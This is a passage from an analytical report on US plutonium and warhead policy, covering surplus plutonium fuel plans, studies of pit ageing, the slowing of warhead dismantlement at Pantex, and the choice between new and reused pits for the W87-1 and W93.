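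The department has also decided to restart HB-Line, a plutonium processing line at Savannah River that it shut down in 2018. Nuclear News' *Return of the HB Line at SRS* (2026) reports that workers had flushed its pipes and removed most of the material, but left the line able to reopen. The restart will take several years. Officials say in the Department of Energy's *DOE’s Office of Environmental Management Restarts One-of-a-Kind Facility in South Carolina* (2026) that HB-Line will help make mixed-oxide fuel and finish their plutonium disposal work 10 to 13 years sooner.

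The plan appeals to the government, which has paid for decades of storage and one failed plant and would like someone else to pay now. But it is hard to find a use for the fuel, since the country still has no reactor designed for it and uranium is cheaper. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, told Kovac that the Japanese had spent billions of dollars on a similar effort that was still not operating.

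In a letter published by the Office of Senator Ed Markey (2025), three Democrats in Congress asked Trump to cancel the plan. They argued that the United States had discouraged other countries from using plutonium fuel for fifty years and could hardly continue to do so while using it at home. They also cited the old estimates of $49 billion and $20 billion. These are a poor guide to the new programme's costs, because they are for a plant the government no longer intends to build and the companies are now supposed to pay. The warning that 20 tons would be enough for about 2,000 bombs is, if anything, cautious, since at the average of 3.3 kilograms per pit it is enough for about 6,000 pits.

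Reactor use could meet the spent fuel standard if the companies ran the fuel long enough and then left the plutonium in it. But Trump's order also promotes reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel and would remove the barrier the reactor created. The department has also said that companies might use some of the material for research and development, which need not involve putting it through a reactor.

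Opponents may go to court. On 8 September 2026 the South Carolina Environmental Law Project (2026) wrote to the department on behalf of two campaign groups and a resident near Savannah River, arguing that the department could not change its disposal programme so drastically without a new environmental review. The lawyers asked for an answer within 30 days. The threat is credible because they had already forced NNSA to carry out such a review of pit production.

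### Taking pits from the reserve

The companies' plutonium might come partly from pits that the government had been keeping for weapons. *Democrats alarmed as Trump eyes weapons material to fuel nuclear reactors* (Colman, 2025) described an internal department memo of 31 July 2025 under which more than a fifth of the plutonium would come from pits. The memo recommended 25 tons for industry, according to E&E News' *DOE chooses companies for possible use of plutonium to fuel nuclear reactors*, so at least 5 tons would come from pits.

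*Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks why the department would need these pits when it already had 34 tons set aside for disposal. One possible answer is that most of the surplus is in pits. GAO's figures leave only about 17 tons outside pits, excluding the remaining 12 percent of the inventory, which is presumably spent fuel. Some of those 17 tons had to leave South Carolina anyway. Assembling 20 or 25 tons would be hard without opening some pits, and these could all be surplus ones.

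The Democrats' letter, however, mentions about 5 tons from reserve pits. At the average weight per pit, that would be about 1,500 pits, or roughly a third of the reserve if the usual estimate of 4,000 to 5,000 is right. The three members wrote only "we have learned" and gave no source. The department has not publicly confirmed moving any pits from the reserve to the surplus in 2026, or from the surplus back to weapons use.

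Markey has campaigned for nuclear arms reductions for decades, yet he and his colleagues objected to destroying these pits. They argued that the United States could reuse old pits in place of some new ones, so destroying them would strengthen the case for a larger pit factory. A former department official made a related point to Colman from the weapons program's perspective, saying that giving up existing pits would be "a huge shift" with pit production behind schedule.

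### How much has left weapon-usable form

No official running total is public, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. By 2019, 4 or 5 of the 61.5 tons were no longer in the inventory, presumably because they had been buried as waste. Since then NNSA has been diluting the 6 tons approved in 2016. The total buried is therefore between about 5 tons (8 percent of the surplus), if very little of that 6 tons has been buried, and about 11 tons (17 percent), if all of it has. The lower end seems more likely, because officials would not expect HB-Line to save 10 to 13 years if the work were nearly done.

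This estimate counts burial at WIPP as disposal, as NNSA does. By the stricter spent fuel standard, the government has disposed of about 140 kilograms, the plutonium in the French test fuel. Roughly 7 more tons were probably already in spent fuel when the government declared them surplus, so they needed no treatment.

Hardly any of the buried plutonium seems to have come from surplus pits, since the 6 tons approved for dilution were non-pit material and the earlier waste was largely scrap. Los Alamos has taken some pits apart and turned the metal into oxide, but has gone no further. Nearly all the rest of the 33.3 tons is probably still in intact pits.

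## How long a stored pit stays usable, from the 2006 study to the 2026 one

Pits continue to decay radioactively in storage, but published estimates suggest that most will last much longer than a few decades. The United States would lose capability if stored pits wore out sooner than that. Rocky Flats made almost all the pits in the present stockpile between 1978 and 1989, so they are now 37 to 48 years old. In 2006 the weapons laboratories estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years. Nobody has tested a pit that old in a nuclear explosion, and the estimates do not cover every type in storage.

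### What decay does to the metal

About one plutonium-239 atom in 30,000 decays each year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*. A pit loses less than 0.2 percent of its plutonium this way in 50 years, which hardly matters, but the damage to the remaining metal is more of a concern. Each decaying atom emits a helium nucleus and becomes uranium. Spaulding writes that as these two fly apart through the crystal, they knock about 2,500 other atoms out of place. Combined with the decay rate, this implies that the average atom in a pit moves about once every 12 years.

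About 90 percent of the displaced atoms return to a normal position within a fraction of a second, a repair process called annealing. The rest leave gaps in the crystal and lodge between other atoms. After about ten years, repair roughly keeps pace with new damage, and the spacing between atoms levels off. There may also be a slower repair process that takes 10 to 20 years or more. Raymond Jeanloz, a physicist who worked on the 2006 review, describes it in *NNSA Delays Urgent Research on Plutonium “Pit” Aging* (2024), a press release by Nuclear Watch New Mexico and two other campaign groups.

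The helium stays in the metal and gathers in tiny bubbles. Some of the plutonium also turns into other elements. About 0.5 percent of a new pit is plutonium-241. Half of this becomes americium within 14.4 years, and americium splits less readily. In *Pit Lifetime*, Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) judged that pits would last from several hundred to over a thousand years if these changes in composition were the only kind of ageing.

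Scientists worried more about sudden changes. Weapons plutonium contains a little gallium, which keeps it in a form that is easy to shape. Pure plutonium at room temperature is brittle and much denser, and a pit that changed to that form would shrink and distort. Spaulding cites research suggesting that the change would take 10,000 years or more at normal temperatures.

Another fear was void swelling, which affects some reactor steels. Gaps in the crystal merge into larger holes, and the metal starts to swell after years with no visible change. Los Alamos scientists once thought this might begin in plutonium after 10 to 100 years. Nobody has observed it in plutonium, and Hemley and colleagues suggested it may never happen because the atoms in weapons plutonium are already loosely packed, so disturbing them tends to push them closer together.

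The remaining concern is gradual change in strength, since old plutonium is stronger and more brittle than new plutonium in tests that slowly pull samples apart. Explosives in a weapon crush the metal much faster and under enormous pressure, and Hemley and colleagues said it was unclear how far the slow tests applied. How aging affects strength under those conditions is still the hardest part of the problem, because a small change in how the metal flows could affect how well the pit compresses.

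A pit also contains other metals, which can corrode if the pit is badly stored. In some designs, workers can separate the plutonium mechanically and replace the other parts. In others, the layers are bonded, and separating them may take machining or chemical processing.

### When a pit is too old

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, defines a pit's lifetime in *Plutonium Aging* (2026) as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin in a particular weapon. The same pit can therefore have different lifetimes in different warheads. GAO adds that each warhead type has its own military requirements and operating environment, which can affect how the plutonium ages.

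Hemley and colleagues assumed in JASON's 2006 review that ageing reduces a primary's margin by a steady amount each year. The uncertainty in the margin also grows, because nobody knows the exact rate. The pit reaches the end of its life when the uncertainty is as large as the margin.

How long a pit stays usable depends on the warhead it is in, as the invented figures used earlier for a reused pit illustrate. In the pit's original warhead, the primary has a margin of 30 units and an uncertainty of 10 when the pit is new. If ageing reduces the margin by 0.1 units a year, the gap of 20 closes after 200 years, or after 133 if the uncertainty also grows by 0.05 units a year. In the other warhead, the margin is 20 and the uncertainty 16, so the gap of 4 closes after 40 years, or after 27 if the uncertainty grows. A 50-year-old pit would therefore already be too old for the other warhead, even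 though it could stay in its original one for many more decades.

Hemley and colleagues considered plutonium ageing less important than managing margins. They found that primaries with large margins would keep those margins for more than a century. For primaries with small margins, the calculated lifetime depended heavily on how the laboratories combined the uncertainties.

### The 2006 assessments

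The Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories began a joint study of pit ageing in 1997. The government was considering a large new pit factory, and the minimum life of a pit was key to deciding how big the factory should be and when to build it (Martz and Schwartz, 2003).

The laboratories used records of nuclear tests with pits of various ages, experiments on plutonium, and computer simulations. Some of their samples came from pits 15 to 44 years old, and others had been artificially aged to the equivalent of 65 years. The laboratories concluded that most pits in most types of weapon would last at least 85 years, according to an NNSA statement quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006). Earlier estimates had been about 45 to 60 years.

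JASON reviewed this work and was somewhat more optimistic, finding that most primary types had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" with respect to plutonium ageing. The others, which JASON did not name in its public report, had "clear mitigation paths", meaning known ways to restore enough margin. The two figures are compatible because both are minimums rather than predictions of when a pit will fail.

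JASON found no sign in the test records of any ageing process that would harm the stockpile's primaries within a century. But GAO notes that the pits now in the stockpile are older than any in those tests. The estimates of longer lifetimes therefore depend on laboratory samples and models.

NNSA pointed out at the time that other parts of a warhead also age, including the high explosive. That matters less for a stored pit, because its old explosive has already been removed and any future warhead would use new explosive.

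### Plutonium aged to 150 years

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory continued the experiments and reported the results in *Plutonium at 150 Years* (2012). Its scientists had added 7.5 percent plutonium-238 to ordinary weapons plutonium. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of 87 years, so the mixture accumulated radiation damage 16 times faster than normal. They kept it warmer than ordinary samples to speed up annealing too. After about 11 years, the oldest samples had reached the equivalent of 150 years of aging.

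The scientists measured the length of small samples to within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. They also weighed samples in liquid to find their density, and pulled others until they broke. The results implied that plutonium would expand by only 0.25 percent in a century. They found no void swelling, and the helium bubbles stopped growing at one or two nanometres across, although their number increased. Livermore said the work supported NNSA's policy of reusing pits and could save tens of billions of dollars in the near term on a new factory.

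Campaigners at the Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes pit production, took the results to mean that pits would last 150 years. Los Alamos National Laboratory objected in its *Los Alamos Talking points* (2012) that the lifetimes of plutonium and of a pit were "two different things entirely" and that Livermore had tested small pieces of metal under ordinary conditions. The objection is fair, since such tests cannot show how a whole pit would implode. But Los Alamos accepted that plutonium ageing did not make new pits necessary for the deployed stockpile.

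The study also implied that less is known about how new pits would age, a point their supporters mention less often. Most of the samples came from Rocky Flats, which cast plutonium and then rolled and pressed it into shape. Livermore expected a new factory to cast the metal close to its final shape, and said scientists might have to study whether that metal aged equally well.

### The 2019 letter and the ten-year plan

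In 2009 JASON again found no evidence that ageing and refurbishment had made deployed warheads riskier to certify (Lewis 2009, *JASON LEP Study*). Congress later asked for another review of pit ageing, but the task was too big for one summer, so in November 2019 JASON wrote a short letter, different in tone from the 2009 study, on what had changed since 2006. NNSA (2020) sent the letter to the Senate.

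JASON still saw no "impending issues for the stockpile", but said that the laboratories had not given ageing research enough priority over the previous decade and that the computer models might not be valid for older pits. It therefore recommended a focused research programme. It also urged the government to restore pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible".

JASON worried about how long it would take to build a factory and train its workers. Even if everything went well, it expected the stockpile to include some 80-year-old pits by the time production was re-established. It also warned that putting an old pit in a rebuilt primary could solve some problems, but the pit would still be old. Other remedies were already in use, such as changing the boost gas to increase the margin.

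JASON's letter became an important argument for new pits, although JASON had not found that the old ones were failing. The plan to make 80 pits a year came before the letter, and Spaulding traces it to 2009 and 2010.

Congress then told NNSA to prepare a ten-year research plan, which the agency submitted in September 2021. According to NNSA's *Research Program Plan for Plutonium and Pit Aging* (2021), the results will help the laboratories assess existing weapons and certify new ones. GAO put the cost at about $1 billion for fiscal 2021 to 2030, not counting new facilities. The U.S. Code's *Certification of completion of milestones with respect to plutonium pit aging* requires NNSA to meet the plan's milestones, with reviews every two years until the end of 2030.

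NNSA blacked out about 40 percent of the plan before releasing it to campaigners. The readable part mentions a new assessment of pit lifetimes due in fiscal 2023, which shows only that NNSA intended to produce new estimates. Nuclear Watch New Mexico took it as proof that NNSA had those estimates and was hiding them, which is possible but not established by the plan.

### The 2026 summary and its release

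JASON finished its full study in March 2026. In the unclassified summary, it concluded that the plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly". It found gradual changes in the metal, but none that raised doubts about the weapons' current performance.

Before 2010, tests of plutonium as old as the stockpile's had shown no deterioration in the properties that matter for weapons. After 2010, scientists began to see some effects in both naturally and artificially aged samples. JASON did not describe these effects or say how large they were. It also gave no new lifetime in years, so the 2006 figures are still the latest public ones.

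JASON again supported a production capability, but less urgently than in 2019. It wrote that the capability "may be needed to provide options" if ageing caused problems later. It also said that measures of performance should inform "schedules for pit re-use and production", which suggests that it did not expect all stored pits to become unusable soon. It did not say which stored pits were suitable for reuse.

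NNSA at first withheld these findings from the public. In July 2026 it answered a freedom of information request from Nuclear Watch New Mexico and the Union of Concerned Scientists by releasing the two-page summary with all the findings blacked out, according to Savannah River Site Watch (2026), another campaign group. The copy was dated 15 July, the day before public comments closed on NNSA's environmental review of pit production. The Union of Concerned Scientists protested in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* that the document was clearly marked unclassified.

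NNSA released the summary's findings on 7 August, after the requests and a threatened lawsuit. Six days later, Savannah River Site Watch submitted a late comment arguing that NNSA should have published the findings while the comment period was open. Liang (2026) reported in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* that NNSA is still withholding the full report, so outsiders can't check whether some warhead types are ageing faster than others.

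### A pit from 1985 in a warhead from 2035

A pit made in 1985 would be 50 years old if NNSA took it out of storage and put it into a warhead in 2035. If that warhead then stayed in service for 30 years, the pit would be 80 when the warhead left service in 2065.

| Assessment | Published figure | When the pit reaches that age | Compared with 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates before 2006 | About 45 to 60 years | 2030 to 2045 | 20 to 35 years too short |
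| Laboratories, 2006 | At least 85 years for most pits | 2070 | 5 years to spare |
| JASON, 2006 | More than 100 years for most primary types | 2085 | 20 years to spare |
| Livermore, 2012 | 150 years for samples of the metal | 2135 | 70 years to spare, for the metal only |
| JASON, 2019 | None | – | – |
| JASON, 2026 | None | – | – |

The pit's age at retirement is within every numerical lifetime estimate made since 2006, but only five years below the laboratories' minimum. An older pit, made in 1972, would be 93 when the warhead retired, which exceeds the laboratories' minimum but not JASON's.

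The comparison also assumes that the lifetimes apply to a stored pit reused in a different warhead. The 2006 assessments covered only pit types in the stockpile at the time, each in its own warhead. Most older types still had no assessed lifetime in 2008, so a pit such as the W68's may be in excellent condition, but its lifetime cannot be determined from these figures.

### Whether uncertainty is a reason to hurry

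NNSA argues for new pits partly because the evidence on ageing is limited. Its 2020 letter acknowledged continued uncertainty about how older pits would perform. According to GAO, the oldest naturally aged plutonium available is about 65 years old, so every estimate beyond that age relies on artificial ageing or models. If the laboratories found a serious problem in 2040 and the country had no pit factory, responding could take many years.

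Critics reply that this is a reason to finish the research before spending tens of billions of dollars. Tom Clements, the director of Savannah River Site Watch, argued in the 2024 press release that NNSA should postpone expanding pit production until independent reviewers had examined ageing and reuse. Spaulding says the laboratories have offered no evidence that any pit in the stockpile is near the end of its life, and that the immediate purpose of new pits is to equip new warheads.

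Each side has claimed more than the studies support. Spaulding says in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that JASON found ageing "doesn't pose a risk" to the existing stockpile. JASON's finding was about present performance, and JASON still wanted a way to make new pits. The Los Alamos Study Group (2023), which opposes production and had welcomed the Livermore results, is more cautious and now says that nobody can claim to know that pits last 100 years or more. NNSA, for its part, has not shown that uncertainty about pits in the 2060s requires it to rush now.

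If the 85-year figure is right, the oldest pits in the present stockpile will reach that age in about 2063, more than 30 years after the next assessments are due. A factory making 80 pits a year would produce about 2,400 in 30 years, fewer than the number of warheads in the stockpile. To replace every pit, the government would therefore have to start before the first ones failed, but it would need far fewer new pits if it were willing to reuse the best old ones.

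### What the next experiments could settle

JASON says NNSA is on track to deliver updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon type by fiscal 2030. These assessments could show which warheads can keep their pits for several more decades and which need some remedy. If NNSA published even a minimum lifetime for each type, outsiders could much better judge the case for replacing pits.

NNSA is also building new equipment for subcritical experiments in Nevada. An accelerator called Scorpius will take X-ray images of plutonium in the final stages of an implosion, and other instruments will measure neutrons. JASON suggested in 2019 that the laboratories explore such experiments with both new and aged pits. The experiments could show directly whether old plutonium compresses differently than new plutonium, which slow tests on small samples cannot do.

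However, the equipment for the experiments is late. JASON wants them to begin before fiscal 2030 if possible, and no later than fiscal 2035. The 2030 assessments may therefore not include their results. The laboratories would probably have to choose a pit for a warhead due in 2035 before they had many results.

Better data could extend a pit's estimated life without changing the pit. In the invented example, suppose experiments reduced the yearly growth in uncertainty from 0.05 units to 0.01. The pit's estimated life in its own warhead would rise from 133 years to 182. In the other warhead it would rise only from 27 years to 36, mainly because the margin there is small from the start. Ageing research cannot make a pit suitable for a warhead that leaves it too little margin, even if it shows that the pit is still in good condition.

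## Retired warheads waiting to be dismantled, 2010 to today

Some old pits are still inside retired warheads that are waiting to be dismantled. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) puts the number of these warheads at about 2,000. Pantex dismantled more than 1,000 warheads in most years of the mid-1990s but only 69 in fiscal 2023, the latest year with an official figure. Retired warheads still contain their explosives and secondaries as well as their pits, so the country keeps more of its old capability when Pantex works more slowly.

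### What a retired warhead still has

*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of the Federation of American Scientists' yearly Nuclear Notebook, estimates that an underground complex at Kirtland, south of Albuquerque, New Mexico, holds more nuclear weapons than any other American site. Most of them are retired warheads waiting to go to Pantex. Other retired warheads are stored at other military depots or in the Pantex magazines. The energy department has custody of retired warheads, even those on military bases.

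The department defines a retired warhead as one that is off its missile or aircraft, is "not functional" and no longer counts in the stockpile. It doesn't say why the warhead doesn't work, but the most likely reason is that short-lived parts are missing or expired. Even inactive warheads, which still count in the stockpile, have had their tritium bottles removed, and GAO notes that nobody replaces their other short-lived parts unless the warheads return to active service. Retired warheads presumably get no more upkeep than inactive ones, except for those in managed retirement, which NNSA maintains for possible reactivation.

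When it retires, a warhead may be in the same physical condition as an inactive warhead that the government still counts in its stockpile. Technicians would have to replace its short-lived parts before it could go back on a missile, but they would not have to build or install a pit.

### The official counts

In May 2010 the Obama administration announced that the stockpile had contained 5,113 warheads the previous September. Until then the government had published totals only for the years up to 1961. A Pentagon official said that openness about the stockpile and dismantlement would help nonproliferation efforts, as well as arms control after New START, according to UPI (2019).

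The first Trump administration stopped releasing these figures after publishing those for 2017. Aftergood (2019) reported in *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* that the Pentagon had refused to release the number of warheads in the stockpile or the number dismantled. The Department of Energy (2020) sent another refusal in November 2020. In October 2021, the Biden administration published figures up to September 2020, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Issues More Declassification Decisions* recorded. It then refused later requests. One refusal, in 2023, explicitly covered the number of warheads awaiting dismantlement, according to Gizmodo.

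The administration refused another request in February 2024, then released the figures that July. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* argues that the earlier refusals may have been unjustified. Because the release came only five months after the February refusal, it is hard to see why the numbers would have been too dangerous to publish then.

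The US government seems to have released no newer figures. NNSA's stockpile page still gives the 2023 total of 3,748 warheads, and the 2026 Notebook cites nothing more recent.

From fiscal 1994 to fiscal 2023, the United States dismantled 12,088 warheads.

| Fiscal years | Warheads dismantled | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | 5,386 | 1,077 |
| 1999–2006 | 1,813 | 227 |
| 2007–2008 | 1,193 | 597 |
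| 2009–2016 | 2,226 | 278 |
| 2017–2020 | 1,065 | 266 |
| 2021–2023 | 405 | 135 |

The highest annual total in the series was 1,393, in 1995. The series omits 1992 and 1993, but GAO counted more than 12,000 dismantlements between 1992 and 2012, which implies more than 2,000 in 1992 and 1993 together. SIPRI sees dismantlement slowing worldwide too, and expects that new warheads may soon enter stockpiles faster than countries dismantle old ones.

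The queue has shrunk much less than these totals suggest because the military keeps adding retired warheads to it. About 2,500 warheads were waiting in 2015. In fiscal 2016, Pantex dismantled 258 warheads, but the stockpile fell by 553, and by September 2016 the queue had grown to 2,800.

Estimates of the number of warheads now waiting to be dismantled vary. Kristensen and colleagues put it at about 1,342 in February 2026, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has published a figure of 1,477, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives about 2,000. The estimate by Kristensen and colleagues looks low. For the queue to fall from the official figure of 2,000 in September 2023 to 1,342 in February 2026, Pantex would have had to dismantle about 270 warheads a year, four times as many as in 2023, while the military retired none. The estimate is also almost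 the same as the Federation of American Scientists' earlier one of 1,336, which the 2024 disclosure showed to be too low. The official figure is old, but it is the better starting point.

### Why Pantex slowed down

In the 1990s, crews at Pantex often worked on several warheads in one room. They could take apart three W68s at a time in a cell, or four in a bay. Pantex stopped doing this when it introduced a stricter safety process in 1999, because NNSA concluded that the added risk outweighed the time saved. Some types, including the B61, were still authorised for it in 2014, but Pantex handled them one at a time. The new process also brought better tools, such as a stand that holds a B83 bomb from start to finish, so crews no longer have to lift it from one stand to another. These tools saved time on each weapon, but not enough to make up for the time lost by working on one warhead at a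 time.

The warheads have also become harder to take apart. Many of those dismantled in the 1990s were small and fairly simple, such as artillery shells. Later ones included the B53 and B83, which are large, complex bombs. Weather also slows the work a little, because Pantex stops work on nuclear explosives when a thunderstorm is nearby.

Refurbishing warheads needs the same rooms and many of the same people as dismantling them. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) lists two weapons then in production, the B61-12 and an altered W88, and five more in development or about to enter production. The Congressional Research Service still counts seven simultaneous warhead programmes in fiscal 2027. NNSA's head, Williams (2026), told Congress that the agency was becoming focused on weapons production.

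A shortage of rooms alone can't explain a total as low as 2023's 69, however. Pantex calculates how many rooms it needs by multiplying the number of warheads by the hours each takes, then dividing by 2,080, the hours one room is available in a year on a single shift. In GAO's example of a warhead that takes 30 hours, one room could handle 69 a year. A big bomb may take far longer, but Pantex has 47 such rooms, and GAO found in 2013 that they were sufficient for all the work planned up to 2022.

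In fiscal 2012 Pantex dismantled 308 warheads, which NNSA described as 112 percent of the requirement, so the requirement was about 275. In fiscal 2023 Pantex dismantled only 69 warheads but again beat its goal, according to the management plan cited in the Notebook, so the goal was below 69. The small total in 2023 was therefore planned, though staff shortages and competing work may be why NNSA set the goal so low.

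### The limits Congress set

In March 2011 the vice president's office asked NNSA whether it could speed up dismantlement. NNSA estimated that finishing the planned work in 2018, four years early, would cost about $212 million extra. Congress provided no additional money for this in 2012 or 2013.

In April 2015, Secretary of State John Kerry announced that the United States would dismantle warheads 20 percent faster. Republicans in Congress objected. *Amendment to H.R. 1735* (Turner 2015), under the heading "unilateral disarmament", proposed to limit dismantlement spending to $50 million a year. A similar limit, which became law in December 2016, capped spending at $56 million a year from fiscal 2017 to 2021 and, with a few exceptions, barred NNSA from spending money to accelerate the work, according to Exchange Monitor's trade newsletter, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No.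 46*. The administration had asked for $69 million for 2017, but Congress gave it $56 million (Reif 2017, *Congress Limits Warhead Dismantlement*).

The cap blocked Kerry's increase, but it probably did not cause the later fall in dismantlements. NNSA spent about $50 million to $60 million a year from 2008 to 2012, when it dismantled an average of nearly 400 warheads a year. In 2017, the first year under the cap, Pantex dismantled 354, the most since 2009. The cap had expired by 2022, and the totals for 2022 and 2023 were lower than in any year under it.

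Funding is less limited now. Congress provided $82 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has requested $91 million for 2027, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The programme also pays for safety studies and the disposal of old parts (Department of Energy, 2025), so a larger budget may not lead to more dismantled warheads.

### The 2022 goal

In 2006 NNSA set a goal of dismantling every warhead retired before fiscal 2009 by the end of fiscal 2022. GAO reviewed its progress in 2014 and thought NNSA was unlikely to meet the goal.

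The main obstacle to dismantling retired warheads was that the military was holding three types in managed retirement. It was keeping W84s and W80-1s as candidates for a new cruise missile, and older W76s in case the refurbished W76-1 had problems. Defence officials said they had no formal criteria for deciding when to release the W76s.

GAO also found the count hard to interpret. NNSA did not check when a dismantled warhead was retired, and counted any warhead of a type in the old queue towards the goal, even though it might have been retired after the cut-off. About 9 percent of the old warheads were due to return to the stockpile in exchange for others that inspectors had taken apart.

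GAO recommended that NNSA consider a later deadline, because dismantling warheads more slowly would keep Pantex's technicians in practice. The Pentagon was meeting the New START limits by taking warheads off missiles and keeping them in the stockpile. It did not expect to retire those warheads until new weapons factories were working, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If Pantex finished the existing queue in 2022, its technicians could lose their certifications before the next large group of warheads arrived.

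NNSA narrowly missed the goal, according to an April 2023 Department of Energy statement quoted by Kristensen and colleagues. The department blamed the pandemic for delaying "a small number" of warheads beyond the deadline. Pantex later finished dismantling the W84s, about 15 years after it had started.

The published totals leave some doubt about how narrowly the department missed its target. The stockpile fell by 1,525 warheads between September 2008 and September 2023. If no warheads had entered the stockpile in that period, and the queue contained only warheads retired during it, the queue could have held at most 1,525. The department reported about 2,000. Exchanges could explain the difference, since each one returns an older retired warhead to the stockpile and puts a newly retired one in its place in the queue. Refurbished weapons that entered the stockpile as older ones left could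 also explain it. Otherwise, several hundred warheads retired before the period began were still waiting to be dismantled.

### The secondaries that NNSA kept

According to GAO, NNSA had declared some canned subassemblies from dismantled warheads excess and scheduled Y-12 to start taking them apart in fiscal 2015. By March 2013, NNSA had removed them from the schedule until senior officials could review their possible use against asteroids.

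NNSA was keeping other subassemblies because it did not know how well they age. Nobody had opened some types for many years, and the laboratories worried that some had deteriorated. The laboratories suggested checking the subassemblies and removing any deteriorated ones from the list of those to keep, but NNSA officials said they had no plans to do so. Some of the subassemblies in storage therefore probably could not go into a warhead.

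Keeping so many subassemblies left Y-12 with little to take apart in some years, and the plant's contractors warned of layoffs. An NNSA official replied that decisions about what to keep were based on national security, not Y-12's workload. Some subassemblies may eventually have to leave storage to supply uranium for naval reactors. Y-12 expected to have enough for the reactors and its other customers until 2032, but after that a long delay in releasing warheads from managed retirement could leave the Navy short of fuel.

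### How long the queue would take to clear

Suppose 2,000 warheads are waiting. The time needed to dismantle them depends on how many are dismantled each year and how many more the military retires in the meantime. The last column uses an illustrative figure of 100 retirements a year.

| Rate | Warheads a year | Years with no new retirements | Years with 100 new retirements a year |
|---|---|---|---|
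| 2023 | 69 | 29 | Never |
| Average for 2021–2023 | 135 | 15 | 57 |
| Average for 2014–2023 | 214 | 9 | 18 |
| Average for 1994–1998 | 1,077 | 2 | 2 |

Kristensen and colleagues say that several hundred warheads now in the stockpile are due to retire before 2030. If dismantlement continued at the 2023 rate, these retirements would make the queue grow. A return to the rates of the 1990s is unlikely, because Pantex contractors told GAO that they could not match them while working on one warhead at a time.

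Dismantling the waiting warheads would add 2,000 pits to those in storage. If Pantex already has 12,000 to 15,000, the total would stay within its limit of 20,000. But GAO was told in 2014 that the Zone 4 magazines were nearly full as then arranged, and that Pantex would eventually have to convert bays in Zone 12 to hold more pits.

### A backlog or a reserve?

Much of the evidence fits the view that the queue is a backlog, meaning that the government intends to dismantle the warheads but has more urgent work. Pantex speeds up dismantlement when there is a need. In 2011 the Navy asked it to dismantle 100 retired W76s a year, which saved about $190 million on new storage buildings. Pantex also dismantled all the W84s, although NNSA officials had thought that the laboratories might try to keep them indefinitely because of their modern features. The United States also has about 1,930 undeployed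 warheads in the stockpile, which the government would use first if it wanted more weapons on its missiles.

The main evidence that retired warheads serve as a reserve is managed retirement, in which the government has held warheads for years while waiting to see whether new programmes would succeed. NNSA also returns some other retired warheads to the stockpile, although officials told GAO that these were usually only 1 or 2 percent of all retired warheads. The members of Congress who called faster dismantlement "unilateral disarmament" evidently thought the waiting warheads still had some military value.

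The warheads released for dismantlement are mostly a backlog, while those in managed retirement are a reserve. GAO publicly described this reserve in 2014 and named the warhead types in it, so calling it undeclared goes too far, but its size is secret and no outside inspector checks it. The backlog also gives the government some of the benefits of a reserve while it lasts. If dismantlement continues at 69 warheads a year, a president in the 2040s could still decide to bring back warheads that nobody in 2023 had meant to keep.

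## New pits or old ones for the next warheads, 2018 to today

The United States is developing two new missile warheads. NNSA wants to build the first with only new pits and the second with a mixture of new pits and old ones from storage. It is equipping two factories to make the new pits. The factories will cost tens of billions of dollars and use old pits as raw material. Critics argue that the country could put off most of this by keeping its existing warheads and reusing stored pits. NNSA's plan to use some old pits in the second warhead partly supports them. But the critics cannot show how many stored pits would be suitable, because the government has not published the number.

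### Eighty pits a year

In 2014 Congress ordered NNSA to make 10 pits in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, and to show by 2027 that it could make them at a rate of 80 a year. In 2019 Congress required NNSA to produce at least 80 a year by 2030, according to Weiner (2020).

Spaulding found no military calculation behind the figure of 50 to 80 pits a year. A defence official explained in 2013 that the Nuclear Weapons Council had chosen it in 2008 because Los Alamos could probably make that many, and that it was "probably good enough". Spaulding also suggests that someone may simply have divided about 4,000 warheads by 50 years.

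The criticism is fair, but Congress did not claim to have calculated the rate from a particular warhead programme. It wrote in the 2014 law that the timetable should "hedge against technical and geopolitical risk" and not depend only on refurbishment. A hedge has no exact right size, so the lack of a calculation doesn't show that 80 pits a year is too many, though it does make it hard to say what the country would lose by making 40.

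In May 2018 NNSA chose to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River, in the unfinished fuel plant. In its own analysis the year before, NNSA had advised against splitting production between Los Alamos and another site, and against relying on the old Los Alamos plutonium building in the long term. A later engineering study treated the 30 pits at Los Alamos as a given and evaluated where to make the other 50.

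NNSA's main argument for two sites is that one could keep operating if an accident closed the other. In 2020 it said that each could make 80 pits a year alone. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that reviewed the plan for Congress, had concluded in 2019 that neither could. Both sites would also depend on the Pantex plant for old pits and on the same repository for their waste, so a second factory would protect against only some failures.

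### The W87-1 and the W93

The W87-1 is for Sentinel, the missile that the Air Force is developing to replace the Minuteman III. The warhead will replace the W78, which contains conventional high explosive. Livermore is modelling the new warhead closely on the W87-0, the existing version of the W87, which already has insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit. The W87-1 will have a newer insensitive explosive and a pit changed slightly to make it easier to manufacture. Los Alamos is to make the pits, and NNSA plans to start building the warheads in fiscal 2031 or 2032.

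The W93 is for the Navy's Trident submarines, and NNSA expects production to start in the mid-2030s. It too will have insensitive explosive, although the Navy resisted this for decades. Savannah River is to make the warhead's new pits. NNSA's cost estimate for the W93 rose from $14 billion in March 2022 to $22.9 billion in November 2023.

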